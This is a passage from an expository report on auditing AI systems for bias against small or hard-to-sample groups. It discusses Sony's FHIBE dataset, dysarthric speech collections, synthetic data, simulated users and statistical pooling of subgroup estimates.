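Each participant in Sony's image set signed a form agreeing to the public release of their pictures and personal details. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists the risks Sony described to them, including deepfakes and catfishing (using someone's pictures to create a false identity). Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then has 30 days to delete the images, replace them with similar ones if possible, and ask everyone who downloaded the set by email to delete the old version. Sony can't undo research or software that already used the pictures, and it depends on users to delete their copies.

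Sony has since moved its image dataset, FHIBE, to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) end the old licences and require earlier downloaders to delete their copies. Deletion requirements like this protect participants but make audits harder to repeat, because an auditor may not be allowed to keep the exact images behind a published result.

#### Labels and exclusions

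*Gender Shades* labelled each politician's gender based on their name, title and appearance. FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and hair type, while paid annotators marked visible features, such as the outline of a face. Sony asked for pronouns because people are usually more open about them than about gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries.

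Participants in FHIBE, Sony's public set of photographs, could also report a disability, but Sony publishes only the totals. Labeling individual photographs would reveal people's disabilities to anyone who downloaded the set. Withholding those labels is reasonable, but it means outside auditors can't use FHIBE to compare disabled and non-disabled people.

Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, as well as adults whose illness or disability made them vulnerable to abuse. Participants also had to pass a short English test.

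The rules on use are strict too. The 2025 datasheet prohibits using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, and certain high-risk tools for work, education and immigration. For example, an auditor couldn't have used it to test the facial recognition software used by British police. These rules keep participants' faces out of work they may object to, but they also rule out some of the most important audits.

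#### Cost and fraud

Sony's suppliers delivered 28,703 images, and Sony kept 36% of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or not following the instructions, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Xiang recalls that the team hadn't thought it was asking for too much.

The images cost about $308,500, and checking, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is about $74 per published image, or $383 per person, excluding pay for the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. At the same average, recruiting 197 people from one group would cost about $75,000. The fixed costs might be lower for a second project, but finding people from small groups often costs more.

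Higher pay for people who are hard to find also attracts fraud. Sony's suppliers offered more for older people, for instance, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of someone else. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 people (3.5%). If the rate was the same among the people they didn't check, about 55 more would have pictures online. Some of these people may be genuine participants who had posted their own photographs, but others may never have agreed to take part.

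### What FHIBE showed about the models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models most often did worst on people over 50 and those with darker skin or African ancestry. But the pattern varied between models, so auditing one model gives little evidence about which groups another will fail. One face detector, RetinaFace, was worst for men of African ancestry with the second-lightest skin type, while another, MTCNN, was best for women of the same ancestry and skin type.

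The detailed labels sometimes pointed to a cause. RetinaFace found women's faces more reliably than men's partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Face-matching models were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a developer could make such a model less sensitive to changes of hairstyle, instead of collecting more training pictures of a group that already faces too much surveillance. This is a good argument for collecting a small, well-labelled test set before collecting more training data.

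Results on FHIBE also contradicted those on another test set, FACET. Models were better at detecting people with darker skin in FHIBE and people with lighter skin in FACET, partly because of how much of the person's body was visible. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, one model had no significant difference by skin tone, though this doesn't prove that it worked equally well for everyone.

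Two older general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2, produced stereotypes. When Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2 what crime the person in a picture had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

Most of the models performed better on FHIBE than on images from the web, probably because people who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. An auditor should treat error rates measured on FHIBE as optimistic.

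### How few people remain in each subgroup

FHIBE has six categories for pronouns, five for age, 20 for ancestry and six for skin tone. Of the 3,600 possible combinations, 1,234 appear in the dataset, and the median one has nine images. Since the main participants supplied about six images each, a typical combination includes only one or two people.

If a model makes no errors on two people, its true error rate for their subgroup could still be as high as 78%. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people, but even if a model makes no errors on ten people, its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

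Sony had planned to include roughly equal numbers of people in 50 broader groups, defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. With about 40 people in each group, auditors could have told an error rate of 40% from one of 10%, but could not have reliably detected smaller gaps. The final set is less even, with 45% of the images from Africa, 4% from Europe, and few older people. FHIBE is still far more useful than a test set that leaves these groups out, but auditors should use it to compare broad groups and treat results for small subgroups as findings to investigate further.

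### Recording disabled people's speech

Speech recognition has a similar shortage. Many people with Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy have dysarthria, which is unclear speech caused by difficulty controlling the muscles. From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for standardised testing had only 16 speakers (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). By 2021, Google had gathered recordings from more than 1,000 people with impaired speech (MacDonald, Heywood and colleagues, 2021, *Disordered Speech Data Collection*).

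The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects recordings that other organisations can use. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, participants earn $180 for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps them can earn up to $90. Disability organisations help write the prompts and review the consent process. State privacy laws prevent the project from recruiting residents of Illinois, Texas or Washington.

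About 2,000 people had contributed to the Speech Accessibility Project by September 2025, but it had not yet started recruiting people who stutter or who are deaf or hard of hearing.

Zheng and colleagues used the project's early recordings, from 524 people, to run a competition. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. OpenAI's Whisper model had a rate of 17.8% without extra training, and the winning team reduced it to 8.1%.

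The final ranking used recordings from 50 people. About three-quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's, because the project had recruited only them for most of 2023. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) gives the shares for the other conditions in the training data. If the 50 people had the same mix, about seven had ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement), three had cerebral palsy, two had Down syndrome and one had had a stroke. Zheng and colleagues sensibly reported separate results only for Parkinson's and ALS. Even for ALS, Whisper's average error rate of 16% is uncertain, because with only about seven people the margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points either way.

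People with the same condition also differ greatly. Among speakers with Parkinson's, the standard deviation of Whisper's error rate was 19 points, slightly more than the average of 18%. *Characterizing Dysarthria Diversity for Automatic Speech Recognition* concludes that this variety is hard to represent in any collection of speech. Mild cases can also dominate a collection. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that the therapists who rated some of the recordings gave most of them the mildest score for loss of intelligibility. A low average error rate on such recordings may therefore be weak evidence of how well a system works for people whom listeners struggle to understand.

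Some labels are missing too. The competition data didn't include speakers' gender, so *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (2025) used a model to guess it from the voice. Such guesses are least reliable for unusual voices. An auditor could have avoided the problem by adding a question about gender to the sign-up form.

The 2026 competition uses a larger collection with a better balance of conditions, according to the Speech Accessibility Project.

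#### Keeping test data out of training

A model that has trained on the test recordings can do well on them without getting any better at recognizing new speakers' words. The Speech Accessibility Project shares its data with its sponsors, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which want to improve their products. Sharing the data should help disabled users, but an auditor testing those products needs recordings that the companies don't have.

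FHIBE's licence forbids training on its images, with a narrow exception for tools that reduce bias, but this depends on users keeping their word. Zheng and colleagues used a stronger method, keeping the test recordings on a private server and having teams send in their models. They also split the test speakers into two halves and published a running ranking for only one, so teams could adjust their models to that half but not to the one that decided the winner.

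If a company refuses to hand over its model, the auditor has to send the recordings to the company's service and can no longer treat them as secret. The auditor should then hold back some recordings for the next audit or collect new ones.

#### Who controls the recordings

Consent lets each person decide whether to contribute, but it doesn't give the group a say in how others use the collection. Some projects try to give the group that say. AImpower's *Stuttering advocates data insights* describes a plan for people who stutter to create their own collection of about 50 hours of speech. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open collection of impaired speech in Akan, produced in Ghana, along with guidance for other communities. On Mozilla Data Collective, owners can set their own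 terms, ask for payment, or run a collection as a co-operative or trust.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, largely because its audience trusted it. Te Hiku has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Community control can produce data that an outsider would struggle to collect, but it also lets the community turn an auditor away. An auditor could ask the community to run the test itself and share only the results.

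### How to use a balanced test set

The overall average from a balanced test set needs weighting before it describes real users. Suppose a voice assistant understands 95% of requests from most users and 75% from a group that makes up 2% of users. With equal numbers from each, the average is (95% + 75%)/2, or 85%. To find the accuracy across all users, the auditor multiplies each group's accuracy by its share of users and adds the results:

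0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 75% = 94.6%.

Neither average can replace the separate figures:

| Voice assistant | Most users | Small group | Balanced average | Average across all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 95% | 75% | 85% | 94.6% |
| After an update | 96% | 45% | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| A rival product | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The update makes the assistant nearly useless for the small group but raises the average across all users. Auditors can see this harm in the balanced average, but they can't use it to tell the original version from the rival, which treats both groups alike.

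Separate figures also let each buyer calculate its own average. If the small group made up 20% of a clinic's patients, the original version would understand 91% of requests there. This estimate assumes that the people in the test resemble the clinic's patients. Weighting can correct a group's share of the test set, but it can't make a test set of members of parliament representative of their countries' populations.

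Balancing outcomes as well as groups can distort the share of alerts that are correct. In the hospital's original sample from group A, 45 of the tool's 121 alerts were correct, or 37%. If the auditor instead tested 500 deteriorating and 500 stable patients, 450 of the 490 alerts would be correct, or 92%. The miss rate and false positive rate stay the same, but the share of correct alerts rises because deterioration is more common in the balanced sample. The auditor would have to weight the patients back to their real proportions before reporting that share.

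### Recruiting testers when a group is too varied to sample

Disabled people's needs vary too much for a sample to cover them all. An auditor can instead recruit a few disabled people whose needs differ as much as possible, and ask them to use the system for their own purposes and report what goes wrong. Their reports are a different kind of evidence from test set results, because the testers choose the inputs.

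OpenAI did something similar in 2023, before it gave the general public a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tried it through Be My Eyes, an app that describes pictures, and the number of testers later grew to 16,000. One reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that didn't exist. Many wanted it to describe people's faces, a use that a sighted auditor listing topics might not have thought of. OpenAI had restricted it for privacy reasons.

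A single tester can prove that a fault exists. If a screen reader user can't send a message because the button has no label, the developer doesn't need more testers to confirm it. The tester can often also explain the cause, which the developer can't learn from an error rate.

Finding no faults proves much less. Five randomly chosen testers have an 83% chance of finding a fault that affects 30% of the group, but only a 23% chance of finding one that affects 5%. Raising that to 90% would take 45 testers. Real testers also aren't a random sample. People who volunteer to try new software are probably more confident with technology than others in their group, and may work around a fault without noticing it.

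Testers can't always tell whether an answer is correct. A blind person may have no way to check a description of a photograph, and a patient may not know that a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. The auditor should therefore save the answers, with the testers' permission, and have someone qualified review them.

A few testers can't show how common a fault is or whether it affects one group more than another, but they can show the auditor what to measure. If two testers with impaired speech report that a hospital's chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, the auditor can recruit more people with impaired speech and compare how often the chatbot misunderstands them and other users.

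## Can synthetic data replace missing test cases?

Recruiting people from a small group takes time, and an auditor of the hospital's alert tool would also have to wait for some of them to deteriorate. Synthetic data, which is artificial records, images or text that a model or rule produces, is much quicker to obtain. A hospital could generate records for 10,000 synthetic patients from group B in an afternoon.

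Organisations in Europe also have a legal reason to consider it, since Article 4a of the AI Act allows sensitive data only where other data, such as synthetic data, would not do the job effectively. Whether synthetic data would do the job depends on what the auditor starts with and what the generator has to get right:

| Use | What the auditor starts with | What the generator has to get right |
|---|---|---|
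| Copying records to protect privacy | Complete real records | How group, inputs and outcomes relate to each other |
| Joining two data sets | Records without group labels, and another source that has labels | How group relates to the fields that only one source has |
| Editing one attribute | A real case | Everything that would change along with the attribute |
| Simulating people | A language model and a description of a user | How members of the group behave |

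### Copying real records to protect privacy

An organisation that won't release its records can train a generator on them and give the auditor the synthetic records it produces. Zaccour and colleagues tested this and other ways of limiting an auditor's data in their simulated audits. Their parole model used 25,835 records from Georgia, and their insurance model used 221,702 from New York State. They trained each model on 70% of the records, audited it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

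The auditor had one of three levels of access: only a confusion matrix for each group; individual records with the model's predictions; or individual records and a description of the model, from which the auditor trained a replica. Zaccour and colleagues then degraded the data by removing people, removing fields, deleting values from the disadvantaged group's records, adding random noise to the confusion matrices, or replacing the real records with synthetic ones.

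For each degraded data set, they calculated the gap between racial groups and checked whether it fell within the 95% interval from the full audit. They did this for the models as trained, whose gaps were small, and for altered versions with very large gaps. The table gives the share of results within the interval when the auditor had individual records and predictions:

| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
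|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without the least important field | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records without the six least important fields | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Records with 1% of one group's key values missing | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| Records with 5% of one group's key values missing | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
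| Synthetic records from CopulaGAN | 6% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records from CTGAN | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records from PrivBayes | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A fourth generator, the Gaussian copula, did about as badly as the other three.

A result outside the full audit's interval doesn't always mislead an auditor, because the interval is narrow and even a near miss counts as a failure. The direction of the errors matters more, and audits with synthetic records underestimated every gap that existed. Estimates from fewer real records fell on both sides of the truth, and their median stayed within the interval. Data from PrivBayes suggested equal treatment whether the true gap was small or very large. An auditor of the parole model would have gotten a result within the interval more often with 3% of the real records, about 230 people, than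 with 7,500 synthetic ones.

Small real samples can also mislead. The parole model's 7-point gap reversed in over 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500, which is surprisingly often. If the model flags about 70% of people, as its published accuracy figures imply, random sampling alone would reverse a gap that size in only about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 5% of samples of 500. Zaccour and colleagues also reshuffled the training data and resampled each sample, which may explain part of the difference.

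An auditor who trained a replica did about as well with a given number of test records, but training the replica used most of the available records. For the parole model, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data for 90% of results to fall within the interval.

The generators probably hide gaps between groups because they simplify the real data. A Gaussian copula models the correlations between fields and draws new records with similar correlations. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce records and the other to distinguish them from real ones, and CopulaGAN combines the two methods. PrivBayes arranges the fields in a network where each depends on only a few others, measures those dependencies with added noise, and fills in each new record one field at a time. If a generator drops a link between race and the fields that drive the prediction, the audited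 model will treat the two synthetic groups alike.

The large-gap results may be too pessimistic, since Zaccour and colleagues created those gaps by relabelling 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group. To reproduce such a gap, a generator has to learn the model's decisions. The small-gap results don't have this problem, but they were hardly better.

Generators can also copy some groups less accurately than others. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of generator on American survey data with about ten times as many White people as Black people. In all 14 settings, the artificial records of Black people were less accurate than those of White people. Even in the most accurate setting, about 8% of Black people's artificial records would have had to change for the figures for a typical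 pair of attributes to match the real ones, compared with 2% of White people's. This gap appeared even though the data included tens of thousands of Black people.

Experiments with invented populations pointed to three causes: a smaller share of the records, more complicated relationships between a group's attributes, and noise added for privacy. Training a separate generator for each group reduced the error for Black people to about 3% in some settings. It helped less under the strictest privacy setting, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's figures more.

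#### Noisy totals instead of artificial people

An organisation can protect privacy without creating synthetic records by publishing each group's confusion matrix with a little random noise added. Differential privacy, the usual method, limits how much anyone can learn about whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls the noise, and in the version Zaccour and colleagues used, each count changes by an average of 1/ε people.

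This worked far better than synthetic records. With the full audit data and an ε of 0.5, which changes each count by about two people, every result fell within the interval. Even with an ε of 0.05, which changes each count by about 20 people, 63% to 99% of results did. Zaccour and colleagues concluded that with a sample of 1,000, an ε of 0.5 or more was very unlikely to mislead an auditor.

But they compared only two large groups. If the hospital published its figures with an ε of 0.5, the 5 missed patients in group A might appear as 3 or 7, a miss rate of 6% or 14%. Group B has one deteriorating patient, so the noise would be larger than the count.

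Noisy totals also let auditors check only the questions that someone thought of in advance. A table by nationality and gender would not have shown that Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) therefore recommends public statistics together with secure access to the real records or tools for analysing them remotely. A synthetic copy could still help an auditor write and debug the code before the hospital's staff run it on real patients' records.

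### Joining two data sets

When a bank doesn't know its loan applicants' ethnicity, Ramineni and colleagues propose borrowing that information from a census through a field that both sources record, such as occupation. In their simplest method, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Draw an occupation, using the average of its shares in the two sources.
2. Draw savings and a loan outcome from the bank's records for that occupation.
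3. Draw an ethnicity from the census figures for the same occupation.
4. Repeat until there are enough artificial applicants, then run them through the bank's model.

They also tried keeping the bank's own mix of occupations, and they tried a method that sorts people into hidden types and treats the fields as unrelated within each type.

The simplest method assumes that ethnicity is unrelated to savings among people in the same occupation. Suppose the bank approves anyone with savings above a certain level. In every occupation, 60% of group A and 30% of group B have that much, and group B makes up 20% of the people. The bank's records show that 54% of people in each occupation have enough savings (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%). In the joined data, both groups have that same 54% rate, so the impact ratio is 1.00 when the true ratio is 0.50.

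To measure accuracy, Ramineni and colleagues split the columns of each of three complete data sets into two overlapping parts, then rejoined them. The best versions came very close to the real data. For a data set on Americans' incomes, the best versions came within 0.002 of the true impact ratio for sex and within 0.003 of the true racial gap in the average of false and true positive rates. For COMPAS, the criminal risk score, the best version matched both racial measures to three decimal places. Results by age in a German credit data set were further off.

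Results are likely to be worse in a real audit. The two halves came from the same people, whereas a bank's applicants differ from the population in a census. The shared fields in the income data included family relationship, which has values such as "husband" and "wife" and so reveals many people's sex. Occupation is much less informative about ethnicity. A real auditor also wouldn't know which version was best, because that requires the complete data. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work consider every complete data set consistent with the two sources, which would give a range for the gap instead of a single figure.

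The comparison by Ramineni and colleagues also casts doubt on CTGAN, one of the generators that did badly for Zaccour and colleagues. Given the complete income records and left at its default settings, CTGAN reproduced the relationship between race and income less accurately than a model that treated all the fields as unrelated. Better generators or more careful tuning might therefore improve the results for synthetic copies, but an auditor without the real records can't check whether they have.

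### Editing one attribute of a real case

Paired tests, which change one attribute and compare the outputs, are easy to run on a CV because the auditor only has to change the name. To run one on a photograph, the auditor needs an image generator to alter the picture. Jung, Yu and colleagues used a generator to change the apparent sex of people in two well-known face datasets in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024).

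The edits often failed. Five people checked 1,352 pairs of original and edited pictures against a list of features such as facial hair, jawline and lip fullness, and 374 pairs passed. Five others then confirmed that almost all of those edits had changed the person's apparent sex without changing their hair colour or smile. The test still covers only the faces that the software could edit convincingly.

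Jung and colleagues used the pairs to test models that decide whether someone has blond hair. They compared the results with a group test on the original, unedited photographs:

| Training method | Answer changed after editing sex | Largest gap between men and women in real photographs | Answer changed after editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47 points | 15.3% |
| Trained to ignore edits to sex | 2.5% | 51 points | 20.4% |
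| Also trained to rely less on related features | 4.4% | 13 points | 10.9% |

The model that did best on the edited pictures had the largest gap between real men and women. Hair length helps to explain this, because women in the photographs tend to have longer hair, but the edits to sex didn't change hair length. A model can learn to ignore beards and jawlines while relying more on long hair, and testing it on the edited pictures won't show this. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model ignores the features the editor changed, but not that it works equally well for both groups.

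When a dataset has very few images from a group, a developer can generate new ones. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this to train fairer diagnostic models, not to test them. They showed experts real and generated images without labeling them as such, and asked which better matched the features of a disease. The experts preferred the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain scans.

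The result for skin is encouraging for training but worrying for the use of generated images as test cases. If these images show a disease more clearly than real ones, a diagnostic tool may also detect it more easily, and the test will overstate the tool's accuracy. The images must also show the disease as it appears in the group being tested. Li and colleagues note that psoriasis is often greyish or violet on darker skin and salmon pink on lighter skin. A generator trained on few examples of darker skin could put pink patches on it, and a tool that recognises only pink patches would then pass the test.

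Another option is to keep the people real and vary something else. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), a test of models that interpret images, uses real photographs to avoid flaws and biases from image generators. It pairs each of 1,505 faces with the same 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Many of the questions can't be answered from the picture, such as whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, so the correct response is "cannot tell" for everyone. The auditor controls the questions completely and doesn't have to guess what members of any group look like.

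### Simulating people with language models

Auditors can also simulate a chatbot's users by giving a language model a description, such as "a 70-year-old woman with impaired vision", and having it write what she would say.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models from 2023 to answer questions as members of 16 identity groups, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 real people. They also asked people outside a group to imitate its members. For a question about what it is like to belong to each group, they made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity for each model. In 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote themselves.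 For non-binary people, the figure was 16. One model's answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, began by pointing out that the writer couldn't see the border.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which rarely identifies its author. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. The models also gave less varied answers than real members of a group, since training rewards the most likely wording. Using a name typical of a group instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real members, but a name can't indicate that someone has impaired vision. Today's models are far more capable, but that alone doesn't identify who wrote the training text.

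*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in four countries who asked an AI customer service agent to do things such as return an order. In the United States, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

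The researchers then compared these success rates with the agent's success rates with simulated users, at six levels of task difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both figures are partly an artefact of how Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty. They sorted the tasks by how often simulated users succeeded in five attempts, then used the same attempts as the simulated result, so chance could make a task look easier or harder than it was. But this affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

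The simulated users had no race or dialect, so the study doesn't show how well a model would imitate African American Vernacular English if asked. It does show that an audit using one generic simulated user for everyone could not have revealed the 11-point gap. The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer, ranging from 67% to 76% on the full set of retail tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. The models' ratings of the service were also often more favourable than people's. In a test of the hospital's chatbot, a simulated patient might list every symptom in the first message, while a frightened person might mention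 only one. Simulated users are still useful for quickly comparing two versions of a chatbot, as long as tests with real people then confirm any claim about how well it serves them.

### What a generator can add about a small group

A generator's output comes from its training data, its designers' assumptions and random numbers. Random numbers contain no facts about patients, so a generator trained on 20 records from group B can't add to what those records and the assumptions already say about the group. Information theory has a formal version of this, called the data processing inequality. If θ is the tool's true miss rate in group B, D is the real data and S is synthetic data made from it, then

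I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, accept that no new information enters, but argue that a generator can make better use of what is there. It can learn how fields relate to each other from everyone in the data and apply that to a small group. They trained a generator on a whole test set, produced extra records for each subgroup, and measured a model's accuracy on them. They then compared the results with the model's accuracy on a large set of real records that they had kept back. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the synthetic estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points. Estimates from the real test records alone were off by 20.3.

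This is compatible with the bad results for synthetic copies, because the auditor in those simulations had thousands of real records and copying them could only do harm. Some of the subgroups here had so few real records that a biased estimate from synthetic data could still be closer to the truth than a noisy one from real data.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a generator assumes group B is exactly like group A, so the alert tool appears to miss 10% of deteriorating patients in both. If the true miss rate in group B is 20%, the generator's estimate is always 10 points too low. An estimate from m real patients has a standard error of 40/√m points, so the auditor would need 16 deteriorating patients from group B for the real records to be typically as close. With fewer than 16, the generator's estimate would have the lower average error, even though it could never reveal a disparity.

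Real generators do learn some differences between groups. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators to see how much the accuracy estimates vary. In their tests, intervals based on this variation contained the true accuracy more often than those from standard methods. But they warn that the approach may fail when a group has only a handful of records, as group B does.

Synthetic records can also make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose the tool raises an alert for the one deteriorating patient from group B, and a generator produces 197 slight variations on that patient, all of which trigger an alert. An auditor who counted them as separate people would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 1.5%, although the bound based on the one real patient is 95%.

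Synthetic cases are enough when the auditor knows the relevant fact about a group and only needs to test how the system responds to it. Suppose separate research has shown that a sensor reads blood oxygen three points too high in patients with darker skin. The auditor could add three points to the readings of the 50 patients from group A who deteriorated. If the tool then raised 38 alerts instead of 45, the sensor error alone would have increased the miss rate from 10% to 24%. The auditor doesn't need a generator to guess the size of the error because it was measured on real people.

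The same approach can help when a tool is used on a new population. Van Breugel and colleagues estimated how models trained on American cancer patients would perform on British ones. They took the distribution of some of the British patients' characteristics and used it to generate the rest of their records. The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they used the American test results. This works only if those characteristics are related to the rest of the record in the same way in both countries.

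A single synthetic case, like a single human tester, can prove that a fault exists, as long as a real user could plausibly send the same input and the right response is clear.

An auditor can also use synthetic data to test the audit itself. *FairSelect* (2026) tested which correction methods removed known kinds of bias planted in artificial clinical data. The hospital could similarly plant a 30-point gap in artificial records, with as many patients from each group as it expects to find, and run the planned audit on them many times. If the audit usually misses the gap, the hospital will know, before asking anyone for sensitive details, that it needs more patients.

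## Can auditors measure gaps with few records or no group labels?

Sometimes an auditor has only a few real records from a small group and no practical way to get more. In other cases the auditor has plenty of records but doesn't know which people belong to the group. Statistical methods can help with both problems, though most rely on assumptions the auditor can't fully check.

### Pooling related subgroups

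Suppose a system makes errors for 10% of people overall, but for 4 of the 10 people in one subgroup. If the subgroup's true error rate were also 10%, a sample of ten would still contain four or more errors about 1.3% of the time. An auditor who checked 32 subgroups of ten people would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one with four or more errors, even if the true rate were 10% in every subgroup.

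Pooling reduces this problem by combining the subgroup's own rate with the overall rate. If the subgroup's rate is 40%, the overall rate is 10%, and the auditor gives the subgroup's rate a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

One common way to choose the weight is empirical Bayes, which uses the formula

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of people in the subgroup, and σ² is the variance of a single result, which is 0.09 when the error rate is 10%. τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across subgroups, which the auditor estimates from how much more the measured rates vary than they would by chance. A weight of 0.2 for ten people corresponds to a τ of about 5 percentage points, so the estimate of 16% is based on the assumption that most subgroups have true error rates within about 5 points of the average.

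With the same τ, the subgroup's own data counts for more as the subgroup grows:

| Errors in the subgroup | Weight on its own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.20 | 16% |
| 40 of 100 | 0.71 | 31% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 39% |

Pooled estimates are biased towards the average, but they vary much less from sample to sample. If the true rate in a subgroup of ten is 15%, the measured rate will typically be off by 11 points and the pooled estimate by about 5. But if the subgroup is very different from the others, with a true rate above about 27%, the measured rate is usually more accurate.

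### Using the attributes that subgroups share

Pooling every subgroup towards one average ignores that some subgroups have more in common than others. Older Hispanic women share their age with older White women and their ethnicity with younger Hispanic men, so results for those two groups may help estimate results for older Hispanic women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses these overlaps. Its model predicts each subgroup's rate by adding a baseline, an effect for each attribute, and an extra effect for the exact combination. It can also include other facts that might explain a difference, such as how often the subgroup's patients were hospitalised in the previous year.

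The model chooses the effects that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)² / variance of the measured rate + λ × (sum of the sizes of all effects).

The first part favours predictions close to the measured rates, especially for large subgroups, whose rates are more certain. The second part is a penalty that shrinks the effects and sets many of them to zero. The model reproduces the measured rates exactly when λ is zero and gives every subgroup the same estimate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

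The researchers tested the method on American hospital admissions of people with diabetes, using a model that predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates, and drew 20 samples of 5,000. Dividing a sample by race, age and sex produced 32 subgroups, eight of which had fewer than ten records. Only six records came from Hispanic women over 80.

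Structured regression was substantially more accurate than using each subgroup's measured rate, and the improvement was greatest for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler pooling methods, including empirical Bayes, did about as well, so an auditor doesn't necessarily need the more complicated model. The main advantage of structured regression is that it has established methods for calculating confidence intervals. These intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should.

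Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to collecting about 56% more records. That helps, but it can't make six records enough when the hospital needs 197 deteriorating patients from each group. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference in miss rates between the subgroups and attribute this to small samples instead of treating it as evidence of equal performance.

### How pooling can hide a fault

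Suppose a system has a 10% error rate for 95 subgroups and a 40% error rate for one, and the auditor has ten test cases from each. The true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, because almost all of them are the same. Even if the auditor knew that standard deviation exactly, the formula would give each subgroup's own data a weight of about 0.09. If the badly served subgroup had four errors in its ten cases, its pooled estimate would be 13%. The fewer subgroups share a fault, the more pooling pulls their estimates toward the average, as if the fault were noise.

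Structured regression can represent a fault confined to one combination of attributes, because it includes an effect for each combination. But its penalty tends to remove that effect unless the evidence for it is strong, and a small subgroup provides little evidence.

Herlihy and colleagues also analysed five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 clips from 105 Black and White speakers. Black men had the highest measured error rates, and the regression pulled their estimates towards the average. The pull was stronger when the researchers averaged each speaker's clips, which is safer because clips from one person aren't independent.

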